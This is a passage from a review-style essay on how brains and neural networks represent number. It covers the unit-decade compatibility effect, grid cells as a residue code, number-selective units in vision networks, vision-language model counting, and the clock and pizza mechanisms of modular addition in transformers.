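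This is probably the nearest thing to neural evidence for a period of 2, but it does not show that the brain uses a periodic code. The brain could simply store the label "odd" or "even" with each digit, much as it stores which letters are vowels. Guillaume and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They note that people judge parity no faster for small numbers, although they would be expected to if they were dividing by two, and that people classify some digits, such as 2, 4 and 8, faster than others. Ten stored labels would be enough to judge the parity of any numeral, because only its last digit matters.

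### Reading two-digit numbers digit by digit

The last digit of a number is its residue for a period of 10, so a brain that represents the last digit separately has at least part of a periodic code. Evidence that brains do represent it separately comes from a task that Nuerk, Weger and Willmes introduced in 2001, in which participants choose the larger of two two-digit numbers. In a compatible pair, such as 42 and 57, the larger number has the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. In an incompatible pair, such as 47 and 62, the larger number has the smaller units digit.

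Both of these pairs differ by 15. The experimenters matched the two types of pair for distance on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, as *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* explains. Yet people are slower and make more errors with incompatible pairs. Compatibility should make no difference if people converted each numeral into a single magnitude and compared the results. *On the perceptual generality of the unit decade compatibility effect* (Nuerk, Weger and Willmes, 2004) describes the effect as inconsistent with a single mental number line.

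The effect has held up well. Sumalvico and Nuerk analysed 68 experiments from 63 studies in *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*. The average effect was large (η² = 0.37) in the 56 experiments for which they could obtain an effect size, though effects varied a lot with the design and the participants. Similar effects occur with longer numbers. In *On the limits of language influences on numerical cognition*, German and English speakers compared three-digit numbers about 27 milliseconds faster when the larger number also had the larger units digit, and about 14 milliseconds faster when it had the larger tens digit.

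People process the digits differently depending on the task. According to *Cognitive control in number processing*, Huber and colleagues found a larger effect when the experiment included more pairs from the same decade, such as 53 and 58, which differ only in the units digit. The effect doesn't rule out a magnitude code for the whole number. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes a hybrid model in which people process the whole number and its digits in parallel. This model seems the most plausible explanation of these results.

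Representing digits separately, as some language models also do, differs from having a circular code with a period of 10. A circular code puts 9 next to 0, because 10 comes right after 9, whereas a magnitude code for each digit puts them as far apart as two digits can be. The compatibility effect supports magnitude codes, since the interference comes from one units digit being larger than the other. People can also read the units digit directly from a written number, whereas a language model that receives "17" as a single token has to learn that it belongs with 7 and 27.

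### Brain imaging of numerals

Most brain-imaging studies of numerals have looked for a magnitude code, often one that numerals share with dots or words. Marlair, Crollen and Lochy (2022), in *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect*, showed people digits, number words, dot patterns and finger patterns in a rapid, mixed sequence. The participants' EEG responded when the number changed, even though the format kept changing too. An earlier EEG study, *Automatic integration of numerical formats examined with frequency-tagged EEG*, found such a response when digits alternated with words or words with dots, but not when dots alternated with digits.

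Valério and colleagues studied number codes in the brain in much more detail, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Their scanner had a very strong magnet, and the scans had a resolution of 1.2 millimetres. Twenty adults with a scientific education saw the integers from 0 to 5 and the fractions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2, one at a time in mixed order. They decided whether each number was larger or smaller than the previous one.

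The researchers first looked for the main patterns in activity across the whole brain, without specifying them in advance. The strongest pattern separated fractions from integers. The second ordered all twelve numbers almost perfectly by size, with fractions in their proper places among the integers. The study therefore found a dimension besides magnitude, but it reflected the type of number, not parity or any other residue.

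They then examined single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that make up an fMRI image. They fitted a bell curve to each voxel's responses, separately for integers and fractions, to find the number it responded to most strongly. In one part of the parietal lobe, this preferred number increased from front to back. Preferred numbers for integers and fractions correlated well there (0.69), but hardly at all across the mathematical regions as a whole (0.09). The map was less consistent in single participants, with the same general layout in 14 people for integers and 15 for fractions.

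The task may have encouraged a shared scale, because participants had to put fractions and integers in order. Valério and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two maps might no longer line up if fractions and integers appeared in separate runs.

The study says very little about periodic codes, for several reasons:

- A bell curve has only one peak. A voxel that responded to 1, 3 and 5 but not to 0, 2 and 4 would fit it badly, and the researchers excluded voxels with poor fits.
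- When they compared patterns of activity using representational similarity analysis (RSA), they tested for numerical distance and for the difference between fractions and integers, but not for parity.
- The integers ran only from 0 to 5, so a code with a period of 10 would not complete a single cycle.
- The task required magnitude and nothing else.

The search for the main patterns could in principle have found a parity signal. But the two patterns the researchers kept accounted for only 36 per cent of the variance, and the remaining 64 per cent could contain a weaker one.

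### Grid cells as a residue code

By contrast, there is strong evidence that brains use a periodic code for location. Grid cells are neurons in and around the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. As a rat explores an open floor, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular lattice. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, explain that the lattices of neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Researchers have also recorded cells like these in neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment.

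The firing of one grid cell cannot determine where the rat is, because the cell fires the same way at every point of its lattice. Even a module, a group of grid cells with the same spacing, gives only the position within one repeat. But the brain has several modules with different spacings. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) compares this arrangement to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several different periods.

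Suppose a rat walks along a track with numbered positions and has three modules with periods of 3, 4 and 5 steps. At position 17, the modules give the residues 2, 1 and 2, which are enough to identify the position among the numbers below 60. The numbers in that range that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 are 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on up to 57. Of these, only 17, 37 and 57 leave 1 when divided by 4, and only 17 also leaves 2 when divided by 3.

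| Position | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 42 (17 + 25) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 77 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The combination of residues first repeats after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, which is why 77 has the same residues as 17. If each module needs one group of cells per residue, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 groups can distinguish 60 positions. A fourth module with a period of 7 would need only 7 more groups and extend the range to 420. The range equals the product of the periods because they have no common factors, unlike the periods 2, 5 and 10 found in language models.

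A residue code also makes it easy to update a position, because no module has to carry anything over to another. If the rat walks 25 steps on from 17, each module adds the remainder of 25 divided by its period and wraps around if necessary. The module with period 3, for instance, adds 1 to 2 and gets 3, which wraps around to 0.

However, a small error in a residue code can move the estimate far from the true position. If the first module gives 1 instead of 2 at position 17, the residues become those of 37. In a magnitude code, a small error leads to a nearby position. A residue code therefore needs protection, such as extra modules or a rough sense of location that rules out 37.

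Real grid cells are noisier than those in this example, their spacings are not whole numbers of steps, and they cover two dimensions. Several spacings also do not prove that the brain combines them as residues. If the widest spacing is larger than the area the animal is in, the brain could instead get a rough position from the module with that spacing and refine it with the finer modules.

### Grid-like signals in abstract spaces

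If grid cells can represent things other than physical space, they might also represent number. The evidence is indirect because fMRI cannot detect the lattice of a single cell. Researchers instead test whether brain activity varies with the direction of movement. A triangular lattice looks the same after a 60-degree turn, so activity should be slightly higher when a person moves along one of its axes, which gives six peaks in a full circle of directions. Researchers usually estimate the orientation of the axes from part of the data and test for the six peaks in the rest.

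Doeller and colleagues found that brain activity had six peaks across directions of travel when people explored a virtual arena. Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) looked for the same signal in an abstract space. Their participants watched a drawing of a bird whose neck and legs changed in length, and then imagined the change continuing. The two lengths acted as the coordinates of a map, and the ratio between their changes set the direction of travel. According to Kaya and colleagues, the activity again had six peaks, in regions that overlapped with those active during spatial navigation.

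Later results are more mixed. In Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, 38 people learned about six characters who differed in competence and trustworthiness, which were shown as two bars on a screen. In the scanner, the participants imagined the bars changing. Parts of the prefrontal cortex had a signal with six peaks, but not one with four, five, seven or eight. In the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best known, the team did not find a signal that matched the region's own estimated orientation. Unlike in the bird study, the strength of the signal was unrelated to accuracy on the task in the scanner.

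The source of the prefrontal signal is also unclear. Liang and colleagues cite single-neuron recordings in people in which grid-like cells were no more common in the frontal cortex than expected by chance. They acknowledge that the signal might reflect the bars on the screen rather than the social traits.

Kaya and colleagues looked for six peaks in the EEG of 22 Italian speakers who listened to sounds gliding between vowels. Vowels suit this test because two frequencies are nearly enough to identify each one, so they form a natural two-dimensional space. They found no dominant symmetry of any kind, and the responses seemed to follow the sounds' phonetic features. This is some evidence against the idea that the brain uses a grid for every two-dimensional space, but scalp electrodes are poor at detecting signals from deep in the brain.

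Even if all these signals come from grid cells, they reveal little about number. The 60-degree period is a period of direction, so it does not show how far apart a cell's firing positions are or whether there are several modules with different spacings. The test also cannot work on a number line, which has only two directions. Valério and colleagues examined the hippocampus and the cortex next to it, and found that activity there was ordered roughly by magnitude.

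### How to test for a periodic number code

None of these studies shows that neurons represent number itself with a periodic code. The numeral studies don't rule one out, because they used ranges, tasks or analyses that could easily have missed it. The dot studies give slightly more reason to doubt that such a code exists, because Nieder and Merten's monkey neurons had single peaks even over a range of 30. But that result covers one brain region in one species, and a code tied to base 10 would be surprising in an animal that has never learned to write numbers.

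A good test would show numerals that span several cycles, such as 0 to 59, and record from single neurons in patients who already have electrodes in place. It would also need a task in which remainders are useful, such as deciding whether a number is a multiple of five. The main difficulty with a period of 10 is that 17 and 27 both contain a 7, so similar responses to them might reflect only the written digit or the word "seven". A period of 5 avoids this problem, because 12 and 17 leave the same remainder but end in different digits.

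The researchers could model each neuron's response as a smooth function of magnitude, then check whether adding a wave with a period of 5 improves predictions for numbers left out of the fit. They could also train a classifier to read the residue from responses to some numbers and test it on others. To distinguish a circle from a separate code for each digit, they could compare residues where the cycle restarts. On a circle with a period of 10, the residue 9 should be closer to 0 than to 5.

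Failing to find a periodic code is evidence against one only if the experiment could have detected it. Researchers could check this by adding an artificial periodic signal of known strength to their recordings and repeating the analysis. If the analysis detects the added signal but nothing similar in the original recordings, that would be evidence against a periodic code of at least that strength in those neurons during that task.

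## Do vision networks develop a number sense?

Researchers can show image-processing networks the same dot pictures they show monkeys and crows. Several of these networks have developed units that respond to number, although nobody trained them to count. Such units appear even in networks with random connections. This helps explain where number tuning could come from, but also makes the tuning weaker evidence of a number sense.

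### From reconstructing images to recognising objects

The earliest network models of number perception had built-in number detectors. *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* contrasts Dehaene and Changeux's hard-wired model with later ones, such as Verguts and Fias's, that learned the ability. In 2012 Stoianov and Zorzi gave a network no numerical task. According to Lorenzi and colleagues, it was trained only to reconstruct 51,200 images of up to 32 objects from its own internal activity. Some units came to respond monotonically to number, like the LIP neurons in monkeys, and others responded to size.

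*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) explains how these number units work. Units in an earlier layer respond to local spots of light or dark. A number unit adds up the output of many of these earlier units and corrects the total for the area that the objects cover, since a few large objects could otherwise produce as much activity as many small ones. Judgements based on the number units followed Weber's law and were about as precise as those of human adults.

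Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) published the first well-known report of peaked units, *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories such as "wolf spider" and "necklace". They then gave it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three sets: ordinary dots, dots with a constant total area and density, and varied shapes spread over a constant overall region.

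In the last of the 13 layers before the classifier, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6 per cent) responded to number but not measurably to the type of picture. Their tuning curves were peaked, and 1 was the most common preferred number. The curves widened with number on a linear axis but had a nearly constant width on a logarithmic one. As with Nieder and Merten's monkey neurons, compressed scales fitted better than a linear scale, but the data were not enough to determine which compressed scale was best.

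To test whether the units carried useful information, Nasr and colleagues trained a second, small network to determine from their activity whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When it made errors, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials, a drop similar to that seen in monkey neurons. These results don't show that the original network uses number to recognise objects.

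### Number units without any training

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found similar units in an untrained network. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), members of the same team describe shuffling the connection strengths, or weights, of AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and testing it with 1 to 30 dots. A summary by KAIST, their university, attributes the tuning to the statistics of the connections between successive layers.

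The result also holds for the network design that Nasr used. In Nasr and Nieder (2021), *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, 16.9 per cent of the units in the final layer were selective for number before any training. Training on objects reduced the share to 10.5 per cent but made the number units much more consistent, cutting the average standard error of their responses from 0.35 to 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1.

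Random weights can produce such units in two steps. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If its positive weights outweigh its negative ones, more dots tend to raise its response. If the negative weights dominate, more dots lower the response until it reaches zero, where most networks cut it off. A unit in the next layer can then combine rising and falling responses into one that peaks at a particular number, as in the models of monkey neurons.

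The table below shows a simplified case with one falling unit and one rising unit, plus a constant baseline of 2 where needed:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 − falling − rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + falling − rising | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 − falling + rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
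| 2 + falling + rising | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When the nonlinear step is a cut-off at zero, only the first combination peaks at a middle number. The other three respond most at one or both ends of the range, so a researcher would record them as "preferring" 1 or 16. With random signs, three in four units would therefore be recorded as preferring one of these extremes.

Nasr and Nieder found such a pile-up in untrained networks, where preferred numbers clustered at the ends of the range. After training, preferred numbers were spread more evenly, which is closer to what Nieder and Merten found in monkey neurons. The same problem affects units tuned to zero, which made up about 20 per cent of the trained network's number units. These units responded more to one dot than to two, as zero neurons in monkeys and crows do, but any unit whose response falls steadily with number will look as if it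 prefers zero.

One result does not fit the two-step explanation well. Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.5 per cent of units in their trained network's final layer were purely rising or falling, and only 0.9 and 2.3 per cent in the two layers before it. Removing all of them left the peaked units' tuning almost unchanged and lowered accuracy on the matching task only from 81 to 77 per cent. The explanation could still hold if many more units rise or fall with number while also responding to size or position, because these would fail a strict test for number units but could still supply the signal. Trained and untrained networks may also produce their peaks in different ways.

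The untrained networks support the idea that inductive bias contributes to number tuning, because learning cannot explain tuning that exists before it. Zorzi and Testolin reached a similar conclusion with a network that had fixed spot filters in its first layer and random weights in its second. A trained readout could compare numbers with a Weber fraction of about 0.35, which improved to 0.20 as the second layer learned to reconstruct images.

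But this bias isn't specific to number. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) found units selective for faces in randomly connected networks too. The design of convolutional networks also drew on discoveries about cells in the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance to animals may come from engineers having copied the brain.

### What changes when a network learns number

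If number units that arise without number training were the foundation of later number skills, they should survive when a network learns to name quantities. Mistry, Strock and colleagues tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023), using a network whose four layers stand for successive areas of the visual pathway, ending in the intraparietal sulcus, part of the parietal lobe. They took a network that could already recognise objects and trained it to identify how many dots were in a set, from 1 to 9. Its accuracy rose from 13 per cent, close to chance, to 99.6 per cent.

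Only 2.9 per cent of the original number units in the parietal layer still preferred the same number after training on number, while 80 per cent lost their selectivity and 17 per cent switched to another number. Removing the units that kept their preference did no harm, but they made up only about 0.2 per cent of the layer, and a network can probably lose almost any group that small. Tuning in this layer resembled recordings from monkeys only after the training on number, which conflicts with Nasr's finding that training on objects is enough.

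The reorganisation also differs from what Viswanathan and Nieder found in monkeys, whose VIP neurons responded much as before after number training. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Mistry and colleagues followed each unit through training, whereas a comparison of whole populations could miss individual cells that switched. Their network also had to name exact numbers, which is harder than matching two pictures.

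A network can also learn about number without being trained to report it. Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, modelled a child who puts objects into a bowl, takes them out or shakes the bowl. They trained a network to identify each action from pictures taken before and after it, using at most three objects. They then gave the network pictures with up to 30 objects and examined its two-dimensional internal representation.

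The pictures fell along a single line, ordered by the number of objects. Each number from 0 to about 6 formed a separate cluster, much as people recognise small sets at a glance, while the clusters for larger numbers merged. A picture's position on the line gave a fairly good estimate of the number of objects up to 30, but slightly underestimated larger sets, as people do. However, the network became worse at identifying the action once there were more than three objects.

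This is good evidence that a number line doesn't require number labels. It is weaker evidence that the order comes from the learning system, because putting in and taking out move the number up and down by one, so training a network to distinguish them strongly favors placing 2 between 1 and 3.

Selection for finding food can have a similar effect. Zorzi and Testolin describe a simulation by Hope and colleagues in which 200 artificial agents searched a grid for food. The more successful agents passed on their network settings, with small random changes. Many evolved to choose the larger of two amounts, using units whose activity rose or fell with quantity, although about a fifth still chose at random. The agents had an easier problem than animals do, because each item of food activated exactly one input unit, so the size of the items could not be confused with their number.

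### How selective are the number units?

The strongest criticism of the early studies is about their statistical test. Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as selective if number had a significant effect on its response and the type of picture did not. With a threshold of 1 per cent, chance alone should make about 376 of 37,632 units appear to respond to number. They found 3,601 selective units, so chance responses to number cannot account for most of them.

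The second half of the test is more of a problem because it treats the failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. Nasr and colleagues used only seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type, which may be too few to detect an effect of area, so a unit that responded to both number and area could easily pass.

Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more pictures, and Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) report the results in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*. The share of selective units fell from 9.6 per cent to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures per combination, and to zero with 80. Nasr and Nieder later used 40 pictures per combination and still found that 10.5 per cent of units were selective. But their pictures contained only 0 to 4 dots, and many units may respond because a blank picture is so different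 from the others.

Brandes and colleagues also considered whether dots were too unlike the photographs used in training. They trained new networks on computer-generated images of everyday objects and tested them on 16,000 similar images. In a network trained on object recognition, only 0.39 per cent of the final-layer units passed, and most of these preferred 1. In a network trained to classify number, 19 units passed (0.05 per cent), all preferring 28 or 30. Yet this second network classified 16 numbers reasonably well, with an average score of 0.57 (where 1 is perfect) across three sets of images, one of which showed unfamiliar objects.

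A network can therefore judge number without units dedicated to it, by combining many units that each respond to number and something else. Mistry's network supports this interpretation, since 86 per cent of the units in its parietal layer responded to both number and the type of picture after training. Brandes and colleagues also cite Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), who could read number from an object-recognition network more accurately after excluding the selective units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports a group code for number in a trained AlexNet but not in an untrained one.

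So the fall to zero does not mean these networks lack information about number. With enough pictures, even a tiny effect of area becomes statistically significant, so almost no unit will pass as purely numerical. The same would probably be true of many neurons. Researchers select number neurons in animals with essentially the same test, often from a limited number of trials, so the percentages for both networks and brains depend partly on how much data was collected. It would be more useful to report how strongly each unit responds to number compared with other features.

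### Number, area or contrast?

As with animals, the units may respond to some visual feature other than number. Even in Nasr's control pictures, more dots meant more edges, so the response of a unit that tracked total edge length or contrast energy could rise with number in all three sets. Its response should also differ between sets, because edge length grows faster in some than in others, but seven pictures might be too few to show this.

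*Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2019) measured the influence of such features instead of trying to eliminate them. The researchers asked 40 people which of two dot pictures had more dots, and gave the same task to 144 networks that had first learned to reconstruct similar images. The pictures varied independently in number, dot size and spacing. Number had the largest influence on people's choices, but size or spacing also affected 35 of the 40.

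Number influenced the networks' choices more as they gained experience. After one pass through the training images, their choices depended slightly more on the total perimeter of the dots than on number. After 200 passes, number was clearly the main influence, and the networks' Weber fraction had improved from 0.32 to 0.22. Children also become less dependent on other visual features as they grow up. Even after 200 passes, number was one of several features that the networks encoded, and in a representational similarity analysis (RSA), perimeter matched their internal activity as well as number did.

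Much simpler models can also be sensitive to number. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, obtained this sensitivity without any learning, using two operations common in early vision. Centre-surround filters respond to spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, and divisive normalization divides each filter's response by the activity of its neighbours. Roughly speaking, a large dot activates more filters than a small one, but these filters also reduce one another's responses, so their sum depends mostly on the number of dots and much less on dot size. In Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, random weights and inhibition between neighbouring units were enough to make numbers harder to tell apart when they were close together or large.

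If two simple operations are enough, finding number units in a 13-layer network reveals little about object recognition. The number signal is still valid, because an animal judging number needs a response that stays nearly the same when dot size and spacing change, however simple its source. But the simple models explain monotonic sensitivity better than peaked tuning, which needs a further step like the one in the table above.

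### A robot that learns to count

Most of these networks process a whole set at once, whereas counting happens one item at a time. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm with a wrist camera moved from object to object in sets of up to ten. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned to give the count and to predict the arm's next position.

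With a tenth of the training data, the robot's network reached 96.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.6 per cent for a network that received only images. Both had been pretrained on photographs, which raised the robot network's accuracy but lowered that of the vision-only network. Without pretraining, the gap was smaller, at 90.1 against 75.4 per cent. With all the training data, the gap nearly disappeared, at 100 against 97.6 per cent.

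The movements did not need to match the images. When the researchers shuffled the arm positions between training examples, accuracy was still 96.6 per cent. They conclude that predicting movement constrains learning instead of supplying information about number. But the vision-only networks lacked the recurrent part and processed either a single image or an average over the sequence. Some of the advantage may therefore come from memory, and a recurrent network without arm positions would be a better control.

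Of the 512 units the researchers analysed, 144 responded more strongly as number increased and 140 responded more weakly, with both changes roughly logarithmic. Some individual units responded most to 2, 5 or 8, but preferred numbers again clustered at the ends of the range. Small numbers were also more common in the training data, so the compressed scale could come from the data, the counting task or the network.

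The network's activity also rotated by about 31 degrees for each object it counted. Counting ten objects rotates it less than a full turn, so the rotation works as a magnitude code rather than a periodic one.

The studies used different tests and numbers of pictures, so the shares in this table give only a rough comparison:

| Network's training | Selective units | Tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
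| Reconstruct images | some | monotonic | Zorzi and Testolin |
| Recognise objects | 9.6% | peaked, most often at 1 | Nasr and colleagues |
| None | 16.9% | variable, mostly at the extremes | Nasr and Nieder |
| Recognise objects, then name 1–9 dots | 6% before number training | sharp peaks only after number training | Mistry and colleagues |
| Recognise objects, larger test | 0.39% | mostly at 1 | Brandes and colleagues |
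| Count with a robot arm | 55% | rising or falling, some peaks | Shangguan and colleagues |

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have to connect a visual quantity to a numeral. Early ones did this badly. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024) tested whether models could say how many objects were in a picture, with up to ten objects in each. Two older models, ViLT and BLIP-2, were right less than 30 per cent of the time and made mistakes even with one or two objects. GPT-4V and Gemini, then the most advanced, scored 74 and 71 per cent. GPT-4V's errors followed Weber's law for some types of object, but Gemini's did not.

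More recent models do better, but their accuracy varies widely. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested seven open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 objects. The models chose from a list of possible answers, with chance at about 8 per cent, and their accuracy ranged from 15.6 to 84.0 per cent. The four best models averaged 95 per cent for one to four objects, 86 per cent for 5 to 20, and 52 per cent for larger sets. All seven tended to underestimate sets of more than 50.

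Fu, Li and colleagues trained probes on each layer to find where the weaker models went wrong. In both strong and weak models, they could read number early in the vision encoder, the part that processes the image. The models differed mainly in the later layers of the language component, where the strong ones kept the number information and the weak ones lost it. This suggests that the weak models encode the visual quantity but have trouble turning it into an answer.

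But the early probes may have detected area instead of number. The researchers trained them on coloured dots of a fixed size, so pictures with more dots also had more coloured area. The benchmark includes pictures with a constant total area, but in those, object size reveals the number, which may be why the models did slightly better on them. A fairer test would train a probe on pictures with fixed object size and test it on pictures with fixed total area, where a probe that relied on area or object size should fail. Fu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their probes provide only correlational evidence, and plan to explore causal interventions.

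## How do networks add with periodic codes?

Researchers have worked out much of how some artificial networks add numbers with a periodic code. The clearest cases are small networks that do clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but several language models appear to do it with similar periodic codes, combined with a magnitude code.

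### Adding by rotating

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face, where the modulus is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and feedforward layers, which process the information at each position. This network had one layer of each kind and received each number as a single token.

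The network learned to give each number an angle, add the two angles, and pick the answer with the matching angle. With a modulus of 10, for simplicity, each step around the circle is 36 degrees, and the sum of 7 and 8 works like this:

1. The number 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, and 8 is at 288 degrees.
2. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees.
3. The number at 180 degrees is 5, the remainder when 15 is divided by 10.

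The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and adding coordinates does not add angles. It therefore needs two identities from trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The coordinates of 7 are about (−0.31, −0.95) and those of 8 are about (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −1 and the second gives 0, so the sum is at (−1, 0), which is 180 degrees.

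Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed sum, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The correct answer, 5, scores 1. Its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring positions are only about 3 degrees apart, so the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and a little noise could make it win. The network avoids this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency k, each step from n to n + 1 covers k/113 of a full turn. At frequency 14, for example, a step is about 45 degrees, so eight steps make almost a full turn, and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, that same wrong answer is almost opposite the correct one. The network adds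 up the scores from all its circles:

| | Correct answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 14 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Frequency 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| Frequency 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

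Grid-cell modules combine several periods in a similar way, but the network's circles do not give exact residues. At frequency 14, the code repeats every 113/14 ≈ 8.07 numbers, so 3 and 11 have nearly the same position on the circle.

### How the researchers checked the mechanism

The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network could now add pairs that were not in its training data, so it could not be relying on memorized answers alone.

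Nanda and colleagues then looked for periodic patterns in the network's weights and activity. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of them. In 433 of the 512 feedforward units, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

The best evidence comes from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports similar tests on networks that learned modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. A few frequencies were again both necessary and sufficient.

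Interventions during training also explained the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs. The circles formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while this accuracy barely changed. It jumped when the network lost its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay, a training rule that penalizes large weights, because the network needed smaller weights to solve the task with circles than by memorization.

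### Do separately trained networks find the same solution?

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All of them used the same method, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Restart 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Restart 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Restart 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Restart 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

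This variation makes sense because 113 is prime. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor, modulo 113, keeps every correct sum correct, and the right factor turns any nonzero frequency into any other. No nonzero frequency therefore suits the task better than another, so the random start can determine which ones a network uses.

Networks can also combine the angles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They named the method described above the "clock". It requires the network to multiply coordinates, which attention layers can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to treat all inputs equally, the network seemed to use a different method, which they named the "pizza".

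The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. With ten numbers on the circle, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is in the direction of 270 degrees. Doubling this gives 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, so the answer is 5 as before. The numbers 2 and 3 also add up to 5, and their midpoint is at 90 degrees, which doubles to 180. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the closest line. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

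This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 0 and 5 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 6, even though the sums are different. If w is the angle of one step, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

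Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with one circle to 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles.

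The pizza method still needs a way to double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the feedforward units do this by approximating an integral. Each unit contributes one small piece, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza method to the clock method. In wider networks, the switch required stronger attention. Some networks may have used both methods at once, on different circles.

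Many networks did not form clear circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves. The circle is not the only solution that networks can learn, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

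### One algorithm or several?

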